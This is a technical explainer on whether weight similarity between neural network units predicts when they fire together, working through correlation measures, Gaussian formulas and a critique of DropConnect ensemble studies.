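# Do weight correlations between neural network units show which units are active together?

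## What weight correlation and co-activation measure

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A *unit* is any element whose activity on a given input is a single number. It may be a neuron, a channel in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, or a learned feature, meaning a direction in a network's activity that researchers extract with an auxiliary network. In the simplest kind of layer, a unit multiplies every number arriving from the layer before by a stored *weight*, adds up the products, and adds one more stored number, its *bias*. An activation function then turns the sum into the unit's activity. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative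 ones with zero:

a(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the unit's incoming weights, and b is its bias. A ReLU unit is active, or fires, on an input when a(x) is above zero.

A network's weights and biases stay fixed after training and can be read from a file, while its activations exist only when it runs on an input. Two neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits can have nearly the same incoming weights without firing on the same images, because comparing weights leaves out both the biases and the images. If one neuron has a much lower bias, it can stay at zero on images that activate the other. Still, both neurons respond to the same pattern of pixels, so it seems they should fire together, and *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) bases a method for grouping neurons on that intuition.

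Comparing weights is attractive because it needs no dataset. *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that methods based on activations must run the network on chosen inputs, so they cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless somebody knows which inputs to probe. But co-activation depends on the inputs as well as the network, so two neurons that fire together on digits may not do so on pictures of clothes. Because the weights are the same for every input, no comparison of them can give the right co-activation figure for every dataset, unless the neurons are exact duplicates. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) faced a version of this problem in *Circuit Insights*. They describe the features of language models from weights alone, then run the candidate words through the model and keep only those that activate the feature, because links that look strong in the weights do not always hold in context.

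### Four meanings of "weight correlation"

The commonest meaning is similarity of *incoming* weights. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, measure it with the cosine of the two weight vectors,

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. They take the absolute value and average it over all pairs in a layer. The absolute value matters for joint activity. Two units with exactly opposite weights score a full 1, yet if their biases are zero they can never fire together, since one sum is negative whenever the other is positive. Jin, Yi and Huang (2022), in *Neuronal Correlation*, leave the sign in, so that opposite pairs and similar pairs partly cancel in the layer's average. The same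 name therefore covers two different numbers even within this one meaning.

A unit's *outgoing* weights are the factors by which the next layer multiplies its activity. Units with similar outgoing weights have similar effects when they are active, whichever inputs activate them. For example, one neuron might respond to a 7 with a crossbar and another to a 7 without one, and both might raise the score for "7". Their outgoing weights could be very similar even though no image activates both neurons.

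Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, describe each neuron in a digit classifier by a single list of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, which contains 784 + 1 + 1,024 numbers in the first hidden layer. Their alternative description is a list of the neuron's activations on 10,000 training images. When they merged similar neurons to shrink the network drastically, grouping by weights preserved more accuracy than grouping by activations. This comparison measures accuracy after merging, not whether the grouped neurons are active together.

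A *connection weight* links units in different layers. Between neighbouring layers, it is a single stored number. For the learned features that Golimblevskaia and colleagues study, it is the dot product of the vector that the earlier feature adds to the model's running state when active and the vector that determines what the later feature responds to. A large positive weight means that the earlier unit pushes the later one up when the earlier one is active, but how often it is active has to be measured on data.

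The last meaning, *ensemble weight correlation*, requires training the same architecture many times, say a thousand, from different random starting points. It is the correlation between the values of two particular weights across the trained copies, and it describes how training links individual parameters. It can't be computed from a single trained network, which has only one value for each weight. The calculation doesn't use inputs directly, and it compares two individual weights, whereas the cosine compares two whole weight vectors.

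### Three measures of co-activation

On the side of activity the word "together" also needs pinning down. The table gives invented activations of three ReLU units on six images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit C | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The *joint firing rate* is the share of inputs on which both units are active. Each pair among A, B and C is active together only on images 1 and 2, so all three pairs have a joint firing rate of 2/6.

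The *correlation of activations* (Pearson's) also takes into account how strongly the units fire. For each image, the two units' deviations from their means are multiplied together. The sum of these products is then divided by the square root of the product of the two units' sums of squared deviations. For A (mean 1) and C (mean 2), the products add up to 21 and the sums of squares are 12 and 46, so the correlation is 21/√552, or 0.89. For A and B it is 3/√240, or 0.19, because A is strongest on image 1 and B on image 2. The correlation between A and C is high mostly because both units peak on image 1, and without that image it would be −0.33.

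*Joint firing relative to chance* corrects for the fact that units which fire often will coincide often. One way to compute it is the phi coefficient, which Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, use for features of a language model. Count the inputs on which both units fire (m₁₁), neither fires (m₀₀), only the first fires (m₁₀) and only the second fires (m₀₁). Then

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁ n₁′ n₂ n₂′),

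where n₁ and n₁′ are the numbers of inputs on which the first unit does and does not fire, and n₂ and n₂′ the same for the second. A fires on half the images and C on two thirds, so independent firing would make them coincide on a third of the images, which is exactly what they do. Their φ is (2·1 − 1·2)/√72 = 0. For A and B it is (2·3 − 1·0)/√72 = 0.71.

| Pair | Joint firing rate | Correlation of activations | Phi coefficient |
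|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| A and C | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

So the pair with the highest correlation fires together no more often than expected by chance, and the pair with the highest φ has a low correlation. Using only six images exaggerates the disagreement, but the two measures can also disagree in larger samples because correlation depends heavily on a few strong activations, while φ doesn't depend on activation strength.

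How researchers define "active" and "one input" can change the figures as much as the choice of measure. *MoEfication* counts a neuron as active when its output is positive, while Li and colleagues count a feature as active only when its value exceeds 1. With that threshold, A would fire only on image 1 and B only on image 2, so their joint firing rate would drop from 0.33 to zero. Li and colleagues also count two features as firing together if both fire anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), even if they never fire on the same token.

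*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the rate at which one feature fires given that another does. This rate can change when the two features are swapped. In the table, A fires every time B does, but B fires on only two of the three images that activate A. A symmetric measure such as φ doesn't show this difference.

Some authors, including Jin, Yi and Huang, take the absolute value of the correlation. This gives a high score to two units that reliably alternate, even though they are seldom or never active at the same time.

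### Clusters, attribution and ablation

An algorithm can use any of these pairwise scores to sort units into groups, called *clusters*, with high scores within each group and low scores between groups. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) distinguish between modules found using weights and modules found using activations. They say the relationship between the two is unclear, though one would expect them to be correlated.

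Neither kind of cluster shows what function its units perform. *Attribution* scores how much a unit contributed to a chosen output on a given input. The score is often the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write the simplest form of attribution between two features as the earlier feature's activation times the fixed connection weight, so even a strong connection contributes nothing on an input where that activation is zero.

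*Ablation* means removing units, for instance by setting their output to zero, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The same test works on single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation of when each weight matters. The explanation passes only if removing the weight hurts performance on those inputs and leaves it unchanged on others. Without the second condition, an explanation broad enough to cover every input would pass.

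### How closely similar weights and joint firing agree

The nearest real counterpart to the two digit neurons comes from language models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one layer of a model while keeping only a few of their own features active at a time. Many features were near-copies of a single neuron in the original layer, with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7 for both incoming and outgoing weights. The researchers then predicted whether each of these features would fire from the matching neuron's activation alone. The median AUC was at least 0.977, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the neuron's activation perfectly separates the cases where the feature fires from those where it doesn't.

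So similar weights went with related activity, but not with equal activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature fired about a third as often as its neuron (a median ratio of 0.34), on a subset of the neuron's inputs. If the subset were exact, the neuron would be active every time the feature was, the feature would fire on 34% of the neuron's inputs, and φ would be about 0.58 for units that both fire rarely. Related activity is also more likely here because a transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output, which favours features that track the layer's neurons. That training pressure does not apply between two neighbouring neurons in an ordinary layer.

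For features that nobody trained to imitate each other, the evidence shows only that those with similar weights tend to be active together. Li and colleagues measured φ between each feature in Gemma 2 2B and its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, computed from what are in effect the features' outgoing weights. Closer neighbours had higher φ with the feature than randomly chosen features did, though the effect was weaker in the first layer than in the middle of the model.

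*Beyond topography* (2025) reports that training adjacent units in an image network to have similar activations also made their incoming weights more similar, though less so than training for similar weights directly. This fits the intuition behind the digit neurons, but inferring activity from weights requires the converse, that similar weights imply similar activity.

Findings from neuroscience are a reason for caution about inferring joint activity from weights. *Why is neural connection weight a weak predictor of correlated neural activity?* (2021) describes the correlations between connection strength and joint activity in brains as surprisingly low, and *Uncovering the invariant structural organization of the human connectome* (2020) found correlations below 0.3 in a study of 196 people.

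For artificial networks, Jin, Yi and Huang propose estimating the average correlation of activations in a layer from its weights, without running any data through the network. They tested the idea on small digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 30 neurons each, and found that the average correlation was nearly the same before and after the activation function. That test covers only one of the two steps in the estimate. The other step is to calculate the correlation before the activation function, which depends on both the cosine of the weights and how the layer's inputs vary together, and how the inputs vary together has to be measured from data.

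## One layer worked by hand: when similar weights give joint activation

Before the activation function, unit i holds a plain weighted sum, zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, and the correlation between two such sums has an exact formula. Let S be the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input over the dataset, and every other entry holds the covariance of two inputs. The biases are constants, so they drop out, and multiplying out the remaining terms gives

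Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₖ Σₗ wᵢₖ wⱼₗ Cov(xₖ, xₗ) = wᵢᵀ S wⱼ.

Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation:

r = wᵢᵀ S wⱼ / √(wᵢᵀ S wᵢ · wⱼᵀ S wⱼ).

If all inputs have the same variance and no two of them are correlated, S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it cancels from the fraction and r is the cosine of the two weight vectors. r equals the cosine for every pair of weight vectors only under these conditions. If one unit reads only input k and another reads only input l, the cosine of their weight vectors is 0, so r equals it only if the two inputs are uncorrelated. If one unit adds the two inputs and another subtracts input l from input k, the cosine is also 0. The covariance of these two units is the variance of input k minus that of input l, so r is 0 only if the variances are equal.

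r and the cosine can differ widely, even in sign. For example, if one unit has weights (3, 1) and another has weights (3, −1), their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, high enough that a method that groups neurons by their weights, as *MoEfication* does, might put them together. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 0.01 and 1. The covariance of the units' weighted sums is then 9 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.91, each sum has variance 1.09, and r is −0.83. The units share a large weight on the first input, but that input hardly changes, like a pixel near the edge of a digit image that is blank in almost every picture. Nearly all the variation in the sums comes from the second input, where the units' weights have opposite signs.

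In the other example, the units have dissimilar weights but correlated sums. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If the two inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might, the sums also have a correlation of 0.9.

Other ways of comparing weights have the same weakness. *Beyond topography* uses Pearson's correlation of the two weight vectors, which subtracts each vector's average weight before taking the cosine. This amounts to assuming a different S. Pearson's correlation equals r for every pair of units if all inputs have the same variance, every pair of inputs has the same covariance, and the sum of the inputs is constant.

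### From correlated sums to joint firing

The formula for r holds whatever distribution the inputs have. Getting from r to firing takes more assumptions. The simplest are that the inputs are Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean zero and that both biases are zero. Each unit then fires on half the inputs, and

P(both fire) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π),

a result that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces back to Stieltjes in 1889.

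The reason is geometric, and *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) explains it for units that switch on at a threshold. If a point is drawn at random from a round Gaussian cloud in a plane, its positions along two directions at an angle θ behave like two sums with correlation r = cos θ. Each sum is positive on half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ. Because the cloud is round, the wedge holds a share (π − θ)/(2π) of it, which is the formula above in another form.

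When S is a multiple of the identity, θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the relation in reverse, estimating the angle between units' weights from samples of their outputs. Under these ideal conditions, weight similarity and joint firing can each be calculated from the other.

The table gives the formula's results for the two examples, each with and without the awkward inputs. It also gives the phi coefficient, which here equals (2/π) arcsin(r), and the correlation of the activations after the ReLU, computed from a closed form in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

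| Weights and inputs | Cosine | r | Both fire | φ | Correlation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1), equal variances | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1), variances 0.01 and 1 | 0.8 | −0.83 | 0.09 | −0.63 | −0.44 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), uncorrelated inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs correlated at 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

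Independent units would both be active on 25% of inputs. With its weights unchanged, the first pair is active together much more or much less often than that, depending only on the input variances.

Jin, Yi and Huang found that the average correlation in a layer hardly changed across the activation function in small digit classifiers. The last column shows that the correlation for a single pair can change a lot, especially when it is negative. Two units with r = −1 before the ReLU have a correlation of only −0.47 after it, because the inactive unit stays at zero however strongly the other fires.

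### Units that seldom fire

Many units in trained networks fire on far fewer than half of their inputs. A negative bias has this effect because the weighted inputs must add up to more than the bias's magnitude before the unit fires. How often a unit fires depends on the distance from its average sum to zero in standard deviations, t = −(w · μ + b)/σ, where μ is the list of mean inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. For Gaussian sums, *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the threshold at which a unit fires on a fraction f of inputs as t = √2 erf⁻¹(1 − 2f), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. This threshold is 1.28 for a unit that fires on 10% of inputs and 2.33 for one that fires on 1%.

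For two units with the same threshold, a general formula in Meyer becomes

P(both fire) = f² + (1/2π) ∫₀ʳ exp(−t²/(1 + s)) / √(1 − s²) ds.

The first term is the rate expected by chance, and the integral is the excess due to the correlation. When t = 0, the whole expression reduces to the arcsine formula. In the next table, r stays at 0.8 but the units are active less often.

| Each unit fires on | Threshold t | Both fire | One fires, given the other | Joint firing relative to chance | φ |
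|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 0.59 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 5.6 times | 0.51 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.0038 | 0.38 | 38 times | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.00026 | 0.26 | 263 times | 0.26 |

So two units can fire together 38 times as often as chance predicts even though each usually fires without the other. The pair looks tightly linked if a report gives only the ratio to chance, and loosely linked if it gives only the conditional rate. The phi coefficient falls along with the conditional rate.

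The conditional rate falls as the threshold t rises because the second unit's sum tends to fall further short of it. When the first sum is at t, the second averages r·t, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8 and t = 2.33, the average shortfall is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the second unit still crosses the threshold fairly often. Raising t increases the shortfall but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Meyer shows that the conditional rate goes to zero as t grows, for any r below 1.

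When r is high, the conditional rate falls slowly toward zero as f shrinks. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, show that for positive r, joint firing shrinks roughly as f to the power 2/(1 + r). The conditional rate therefore shrinks roughly as f to the power (1 − r)/(1 + r), an exponent of 1/9 at r = 0.8 and 1/3 at r = 0.5.

Furman and colleagues were concerned with finance, where extreme losses may occur together, and they encourage the use of models in which extremes cluster more than in the Gaussian one. Strong activations may also cluster more than a Gaussian model predicts. Suppose one image in a thousand belongs to a rare kind that pushes both units far over their thresholds, and each unit fires on one image in 500. Then each unit fires on at least half the images that activate the other, even if a Gaussian model would make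 joint firing much rarer. The fall towards zero is a property of Gaussian inputs that a real dataset may not share.

Pairwise scores also don't determine which larger groups fire together, which matters when building clusters from them. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) shows that Gaussian variables can become independent at the extremes pair by pair without doing so as a group of three. For example, suppose the sums of units J and K correlate at 0.6, and the sum of a third unit, L, correlates at 0.85 with each. For each pair, the chance that one unit fires given that the other does falls towards zero as their common threshold t rises. But if J and K both reach t, the expected sum of L is 1.06t, which is above its threshold, so L almost always fires on the rare inputs where J and K both do.

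All of this assumes equal thresholds. When thresholds differ, even neurons with identical weights can agree only weakly. Suppose one digit neuron fires on half of all images and another, with the same weights and a lower bias, fires on 1%. The first neuron fires whenever the second does, but the second fires on only 2% of the images that activate the first, and φ is 0.10. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) notes that two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have a cosine of 1 can work as a single neuron. This is exact only if their biases are in the same proportion as their weights, which also makes their thresholds equal.

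### Sparse networks with correlated weights

Sparse firing and correlated weights also have opposing effects in the theory presented in *Sparse Activations with Correlated Weights in Cortex-Inspired Neural Networks* (Chun and Lee, 2024). Chun and Lee study networks with random weights and infinitely many neurons per layer, and set the biases so that a fixed fraction f of each layer fires on any input. In their main model, a single neuron's incoming weights tend to be alike when they come from neurons within a distance m of each other in the layer below. They analyse how similarly a layer responds to two different inputs, whereas co-activation is about how similarly two neurons respond across many inputs.

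The mathematics is nearly the same if we fix two inputs and draw random weights, instead of fixing two weight vectors and drawing random inputs. Cho and Saul (2011) do this in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*. They find that a random zero-bias unit that fires on one input has a 1 − θ/π chance of also firing on the other, where θ is the angle between the inputs. They too add a bias to make the units fire more rarely.

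The table of thresholds also shows how much overlap there is between the neurons that two inputs activate. If a layer's sums for two inputs correlate at 0.8, the inputs share 80% of their active neurons when half the layer fires, but only 38% when 1% of it fires. Over many layers, this loss of overlap makes a very sparse network respond to similar inputs as if they were unrelated. Correlated weights counteract the loss. A neuron with similar neighbouring weights in effect adds up the activity of a block of neurons and then weights the total, and these totals vary less from input to input than the activity of single neurons does.

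Chun and Lee calculate how much weight correlation balances a given sparsity. With 7% of neurons firing, m should be about 47. In tests on images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, more weight correlation reduced the error when few neurons fired and increased it when many did. Networks with 17 hidden layers did best near the predicted balance.

An appendix to the same work covers the case that matters more here, similarity between the weights of *different* neurons. This similarity makes the neurons' sums correlated, as intuition suggests. But if the next layer's weights are random and independent, the correlation doesn't affect what that layer computes. The derivation also assumes that the weights are independent of the activities they multiply. This is reasonable for random weights, but training fits the weights to the data, so we can't assume the result holds for a trained network.

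### What the covariance matrix asks for

Given the formula for r, an obvious fix is to replace the cosine with wᵢᵀ S wⱼ, suitably normalised. This is the same as multiplying every weight vector by the square root of S and taking the cosine of the results. The multiplication stretches the weights along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and shrinks them along the others.

However, S is not in the weight file. For digit images of 784 pixels, it has 307,720 distinct entries, all of which have to be estimated from images. The images are enough for the first layer, but for any later layer someone has to run the network to get its inputs, and could then count joint firings directly. The corrected measure is still useful for explaining a result, because comparing it with the cosine shows how much of a correlation comes from the inputs. Another option is to measure weight similarity and joint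 firing separately and multiply them, as one sensitivity measure for small networks does.

Assuming that S is close to a multiple of the identity is a poor way around the problem, at least for language models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of each number in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. On average, the most variable number accounted for about 9% of the total variance, and the top five for about 19%. If the variances were equal, each number in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would account for about 0.02%. The variance is much more concentrated in some models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

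A dominant direction in the inputs can make two units' weighted sums correlate even when their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, one direction carries half the total variance, and the other 999 directions share the rest equally. Two weight vectors each have a cosine of about 0.03 with the dominant direction, which is typical of random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine with each other is 0.001, but their weighted sums correlate at 0.5. Language models usually normalise the hidden state before the neurons read it, so the measured shares of variance don't apply exactly to the neurons' inputs. Still, a very small overlap with a dominant direction is enough to make the cosine between weight vectors misleading.

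### Deeper layers

In the first layer, Gaussian inputs give exactly Gaussian sums, and the ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of a network with a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, each later layer receives the previous ReLU's outputs, which are never negative, generally correlated, and no longer Gaussian.

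The positive mean of ReLU outputs can alone decide whether a unit in the next layer fires. If the sums entering the ReLU are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A next-layer unit that reads 100 of these outputs, with every weight at 0.1 and no bias, has an average sum of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.58, so it fires on practically every input. With every weight at −0.1 instead, it practically never fires. The arcsine formula assumes that a unit with zero bias fires half the time, so it fails here even if the correlation r is known exactly.

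In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) follow means and covariances through whole networks. At each layer they apply the formula with S, then work out how the activation function changes the mean and covariance. In this second step they treat the sums in the inner layers as Gaussian. This is often a fair approximation in a wide layer, because the sum of many weakly related numbers is nearly Gaussian even when the numbers themselves are not. In 50 networks trained on a small artificial task, the predicted distribution of outputs stayed close to the measured one, though the error was larger than in untrained networks and grew mildly with depth. So depth takes a network further from the simple case, but in wide layers the non-Gaussian inputs may matter less than the shifted means and unequal variances.

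One more condition matters for any co-activation figure computed over a whole dataset. Fischer and colleagues make their predictions separately for each group in the data, and a mixture of Gaussian groups is usually not Gaussian. Their artificial task, in which each input is a point in the plane, shows how much this can matter. Points of the first class lie in two tight clouds around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and those of the second class around (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

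If we add two zero-bias units, one reading the first coordinate and the other the second, their weights are perpendicular. Within the first class, their sums correlate at 0.83. The arcsine formula predicts that they fire together on 41% of those inputs, but they actually do so on 49%. Within the second class, the correlation is −0.83, and the formula predicts 9% when the actual figure is about 1%. Over both classes together, the correlation is 0 and the units fire together on 25% of inputs, as two unrelated units would.

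## Weight correlations across many trained copies of one network

Two student theses study DropConnect, a training method that removes weights at random. They use ensemble weight correlation, the correlation between two single weights across many trained copies of a network, and report groups of weights that vary together from copy to copy. These correlations can't show that such a group corresponds to a set of units that are active together.

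### DropConnect and correlated parameters

Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, introduced the method as a variant of dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples. DropConnect sets randomly chosen weights to zero:

output = a((M ⊙ W)v)

Here v is the list of incoming numbers, W is the layer's weight matrix, a is the activation function, and M is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies W entry by entry. Each entry of M is 1 with probability p, the *retention rate*, so the layer is ordinary when p = 1.

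DropConnect draws a new mask for every training example and updates only the weights that the mask keeps. A layer with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so the method in effect trains a family of overlapping sub-networks and averages their outputs. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 800 units misclassified 1.62% of test images after ordinary training, 1.28% with dropout and 1.20% with DropConnect. With sigmoid units, dropout did better than DropConnect.

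Barboza proposed an explanation of this robustness in a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Meurs (2026) describes and tests this proposal in *Analyzing DropConnect Retention Rates and the Block Structure of Parameter Correlation Matrices*, a bachelor thesis at Leiden University. Barboza uses a method from statistical physics to treat DropConnect as a sum over all possible sub-networks. In this theory, accuracy stays nearly flat over a wide range of retention rates if the network behaves as though it had far fewer independent parameters than it has.

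Strong correlations between parameters would have that effect. A hundred independent switches have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but if they only flip together in five groups, they have 32. In a sorted table of correlations, such groups would appear as squares of high values along the diagonal, with low values elsewhere. Barboza hypothesizes that DropConnect works best in networks with this structure.

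Barboza found the predicted plateau on MNIST. Accuracy dropped sharply below a critical retention rate, which was lower for larger networks. The evidence for few independent parameters was weaker. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the copies differ most, gave about 100 directions regardless of architecture. But Barboza had trained only 100 copies, which can differ from their average in at most 99 directions. Meurs saw that this limit could explain the result and repeated the analysis with 1,224 copies.

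### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Meurs used fully connected networks with four hidden layers. The first and fourth layers had 1,024 units each, and the second and third had one of four pairs of sizes: 638 and 400, 176 and 1,012, 316 and 891, or 651 and 508. The data were MNIST and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

To measure robustness, Meurs trained each architecture at 50 evenly spaced retention rates from 0.02 to 1.00. On MNIST, accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of rates and then fell quickly. On CIFAR-10, the plateau was less pronounced and the decline more gradual.

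Meurs trained separate copies of the network with different random seeds and without DropConnect (a retention rate of 1.0). The analysis uses only the final layer, which connects 1,024 hidden units to 10 outputs, so each copy is represented by a vector of 10,240 weights. Meurs computed Pearson's correlation across the copies for every pair of weights. A clustering algorithm then reordered the correlation matrix to put strongly correlated weights side by side, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

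On MNIST, the blocks looked stable between 50 and 200 copies. On CIFAR-10, they were faint with 20 copies and weakened with 50 and 200. The analysis with 1,224 copies covered only MNIST and the architecture with middle layers of 638 and 400 units. It showed that variance fell rapidly from one direction to the next. Meurs concludes that DropConnect can work without strong blocks, but that robustness is greater where blocks appear.

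The second half of that conclusion rests on two datasets. MNIST is much easier than the other, which alone could explain why its networks can do without more of their weights. In *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, Devlin and Sanders (2025) study another way training can fail at low retention, when random removal leaves no path from input to output. That is unlikely to be the cause here, because even at a retention rate of 0.02, a unit that takes input from the narrowest layer, which has 176 units, keeps an average of 3.5 incoming connections, and each output keeps about 20.

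### No activation enters the correlation

Suppose the weights from hidden units 5 and 9 to the output for "3" have a correlation of 0.8 across the copies. When one weight is above its average in a copy, the other tends to be too, but the correlation doesn't show which images activate the two units in any one copy.

The correlation is even less related to activity because it is computed from final-layer weights. These are the outgoing weights of the last hidden units, so replacing all 10,240 of them in a trained copy with random numbers would not change which images any hidden unit fires on.

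There is still a reason to expect an indirect link, because activity shapes the weights during training. With the loss function that Meurs used, plain gradient descent changes the weight from hidden unit k to output c after each image by an amount proportional to

hₖ(y_c − p_c),

where hₖ is the unit's activity, p_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If two units are active on the same images, training pushes their outgoing weights up and down together. So if units 5 and 9 were partners in every copy, their weights might well correlate across copies. The trouble is that "unit 5" has no fixed meaning from one copy to the next.

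### Hidden units have no fixed labels

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections and biases, leaves a network's output unchanged. One trained copy may therefore detect loops with unit 5 and vertical strokes with unit 9, while another does the reverse. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show this with networks that have only two hidden units. They plotted the output weights of 10,000 trained copies, and the most common solution appeared twice, once for each order of the units.

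Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, prove that training preserves this symmetry. If the starting weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution, swapping two hidden units gives a starting network exactly as likely as the original. Training the swapped network for one step gives the same result as training the original for one step and then swapping the units. The two versions therefore stay equally likely after any number of steps. The proof covers common training methods, including Adam, which Meurs used. Meurs also stopped training early when accuracy no longer improved, which doesn't break the symmetry because a swap leaves accuracy unchanged.

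Every pair of distinct hidden units therefore has the same expected correlations. Suppose each copy contains ten groups of about 102 hidden units each, and the units in a group are always active together. Units 5 and 9 are then in the same group in about a tenth of the copies, and so are any other two units. The correlations across copies don't show which units belong to the same group, even though every copy contains such groups.

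Unlike a hidden unit, the output for "3" means the same thing in every copy. So the expected correlation between two final-layer weights can depend only on which outputs they lead to and whether they come from the same hidden unit. This allows at most 45 different expected correlations for weights from the same unit, 10 for weights from different units to the same output, and 45 for weights from different units to different outputs. The matrix covers about 52 million pairs of weights but has at most 100 different expected values.

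Blocks could therefore mark groups of hidden units only if the copies started from the same initial weights or if someone had first matched the units across copies. Meurs used different seeds and describes no matching.

The MNIST blocks more likely group weights by output. If the hidden units are ReLUs, their activations are never negative, so on any given image the update formula pushes all the weights into one output in the same direction. Tsuchida and colleagues also found that, in networks trained to reconstruct images, Adam with some settings moved the average of a unit's incoming weights further from zero than plain gradient descent generally did. If that average differs between copies, all the weights into an output rise and fall together across the copies. But such a block would contain a weight from each of the 1,024 hidden units, so it wouldn't separate any of them from the rest.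 Listing the weights in each block would show whether they are grouped by output.

The symmetry also limits what the principal component analysis can show. The expected covariance matrix has at most 20 different variances along its principal directions. Ten of these each belong to a single direction, which shifts the weights of all hidden units in the same way. The other ten are each shared by 1,023 directions. A rapid fall in variance after the first few directions could therefore come from shifts shared by the whole layer, even if the hidden units don't divide into groups.

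Averaging activity across copies has the same problem as averaging weights. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to activations and to other architectures, including convolutional networks. On any given input, every pair of interchangeable units has the same joint distribution of activity over random starts. Finding out which units fire together therefore requires looking at one trained network, or at copies whose units have been matched.

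### Chance correlations in small ensembles

Across M copies, the correlation between two unrelated weights varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√M. Among 52 million pairs, some correlations will be much further from zero than is typical. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) studies the largest of these correlations, which statisticians call the coherence, including for data with many more variables than samples. The table shows what to expect from 10,240 independent, normally distributed weights.

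| Copies | Typical chance correlation | Largest among all pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 1,224 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

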